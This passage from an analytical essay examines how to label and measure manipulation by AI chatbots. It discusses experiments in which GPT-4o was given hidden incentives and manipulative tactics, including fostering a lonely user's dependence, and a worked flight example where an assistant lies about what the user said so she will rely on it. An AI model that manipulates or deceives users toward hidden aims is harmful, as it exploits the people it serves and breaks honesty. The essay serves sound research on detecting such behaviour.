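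Their experiment follows the same division. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK to ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In two of these, the incentive was harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on the chatbot, and in the other two it was prosocial. The researchers could therefore class conversations as manipulative without assuming that the aim was bad. Afterwards, they revealed the incentive and asked participants how strongly they agreed that it was morally wrong. A design like this can detect people who accept that a conversation was manipulative but don't think it was morally wrong.

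Splitting up the questions may also help annotators agree. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations. Their agreement was high on how far the model pursued a hidden incentive (alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) and lower on how manipulative it was (0.61). It fell to 0.47 when they named the tactic used in each of 98 individual replies. Seventeen conversations are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is what one would expect if "is it pursuing this goal?" is a clearer question than "is it manipulative?"

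The first stage still uses evaluative terms. "Exploitation" can be a moral charge, and Shen and colleagues describe the tactics at this stage as ways to "undermine autonomy". They define gaslighting, one of their 17 tactics, as undermining the user's perception of reality so that she doubts herself, and illustrate it with "Are you sure that's really what you want?" A good tattooist asks every customer that question. He could be cleared at the second stage, but a reader who sees only the first-stage total would wrongly conclude that he gaslights his customers. A two-step scheme works better if the first step uses a name that doesn't imply wrongdoing, such as "questions the user's stated wish".

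The experiment also supports treating whether the influence works as a separate, third question. Shen and colleagues ran several existing automated tests for manipulation on their conversations and compared the scores with how far participants' beliefs had moved. Scores from the test based on MentalManip had almost no correlation with belief change (−0.022). A simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was had the strongest correlation, but it was still weak (0.137). This fits the policy results from Google DeepMind, although the two teams used different models, topics and measures.

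To show users the tactics, some of the same researchers built an interface that flags suspicious replies during a conversation (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*). Their prototype grouped PUPPET's 17 tactics under the plainer headings of emotional, cognitive and social pressure, which people in early interviews found easy to follow. In an experiment with 488 participants, those who saw the finished interface's warnings moved 78% less towards the assistant's hidden objective than those who didn't.

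The warnings also named the tactics and revealed the hidden incentive, so this result can't be attributed to the plainer headings. Every assistant in the experiment also had a harmful objective. A user who sees "emotional pressure" next to a reply will probably condemn the reply herself, and she might resist good advice as firmly as bad. Smith and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment with the prosocial incentives from the earlier study.

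### The harm condition in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act separates identifying a manipulative technique from deciding whether its use is prohibited. The article covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but prohibits them only if two further conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

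In version C of the flight example, where the assistant lies, the harm depends largely on why the user is travelling. Missing a cheap flight for a weekend away is annoying but probably not a significant harm, whereas missing one for an organ transplant certainly is. The assistant's conduct is the same in both cases. In version B, the question of harm probably doesn't even arise, because an honest mistake is hard to describe as a purposefully deceptive technique.

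The Act's scheme still uses thick terms. Its first condition includes "manipulative", and people can disagree about which harms are significant. But the label can't decide the matter alone, because the harm needs separate evidence. The scheme also determines only whether conduct is legally prohibited, so conduct it doesn't prohibit may still be wrong.

Requiring significant harm makes more sense for a prohibition than for a test before release. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold in their experiments, partly because they couldn't ethically expose participants to serious harm. They also say that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. A developer who waited for evidence of significant harm would also discover a model's lies only after they had hurt someone.

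### Keeping the label and stating its assumptions

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova proposes a different approach for research on well-being, which faces a similar difficulty. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an empirical claim, but no one can test it without some view about what makes a life go well. Alexandrova calls such claims mixed. She thinks scientists should keep them, because research that avoided every value judgement would no longer be about the well-being people care about. She recommends that scientists state their value judgements openly, check whether their results depend on disputed ones, and consult the people affected.

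"This model gaslights users in 2% of conversations" is a mixed claim if the definition of gaslighting assumes that the behaviour is bad. Following Alexandrova, a developer could keep the word and state the assumption beside the figure, for example, "We count deliberate falsehoods about what a user said, and we assume that these always count against a reply." The developer could then count all such falsehoods, deliberate or not, to satisfy critics who think careless mistakes are just as bad. If one model does worse than another on both counts, the dispute doesn't affect which one to fix first. If the order changes, the developer should publish both counts.

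If McDowell is right, this approach has an advantage over neutral descriptions, because annotators can keep using their sense of what is objectionable about gaslighting. It also gives a fairly honest description of what they are doing. Consulting the people affected would mean asking chatbot users. Akbulut and colleagues instead chose their cues with the help of professors, whose labels barely agreed with laypeople's on the difficult cases.

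Stating an assumption doesn't justify it, and the approach works better for some labels than for others. Nearly everyone will accept that lying to people about what they said is bad. But most readers would reject the assumption that emotional language always counts against a reply, because emotional language is appropriate in a letter of condolence, for example. A neutral description is the better choice for emotional language.

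### Coding the three flight conversations

The table shows how an annotator might code the flight example under each kind of scheme. The first scheme provides the word "gaslighting" with no definition. Under the second, the annotator records whether the reply contradicts the user's account of what she said. Under the third, the annotator records the facts and then gives a verdict with a reason.

| Version | "Gaslighting" | "Contradicts the user's account" | Two steps: facts | Two steps: verdict |
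|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user did say the 12th | No | Yes | Contradicts her; true | Nothing counts against it |
| B: the assistant is mistaken | Probably no, but annotators may differ | Yes | Contradicts her; false; no intent to mislead | Careless, if it could have checked the log |
| C: the assistant lies to make her rely on it | Yes | Yes | Contradicts her; false; meant to mislead | Pro tanto wrong, and nothing outweighs it |

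The condemning label separates A from C, but an annotator has to guess about B. If she writes "no" for both A and B, the record doesn't show that only one of those replies was accurate. The neutral description is the easiest to apply consistently, but on its own it can't be used to find bad replies, because the correct answer gets the same code as the lie.

The two-step scheme keeps the differences and lets people disagree about the verdict while agreeing on the facts. A colleague who thinks honest mistakes are blameless can change the verdict on B without changing the facts recorded for it. In the earlier variation, where the person typing is a violent husband trying to find out when his wife is leaving, the facts column would match C's, but the verdict would be that the lie was justified. The scheme's main drawback is that an annotator has to answer several questions about each reply instead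 of one. A developer with a million replies could have an LLM judge fill in the facts, then ask people for verdicts only on the false replies.

The table also assumes that the annotator knows what the assistant was trying to do. If she has only the log, she should write "unknown" under intent for both B and C. Her verdict should be that the reply was wrong if the assistant knew the date and careless if it didn't. She couldn't record that answer on a sheet with a single box for gaslighting.
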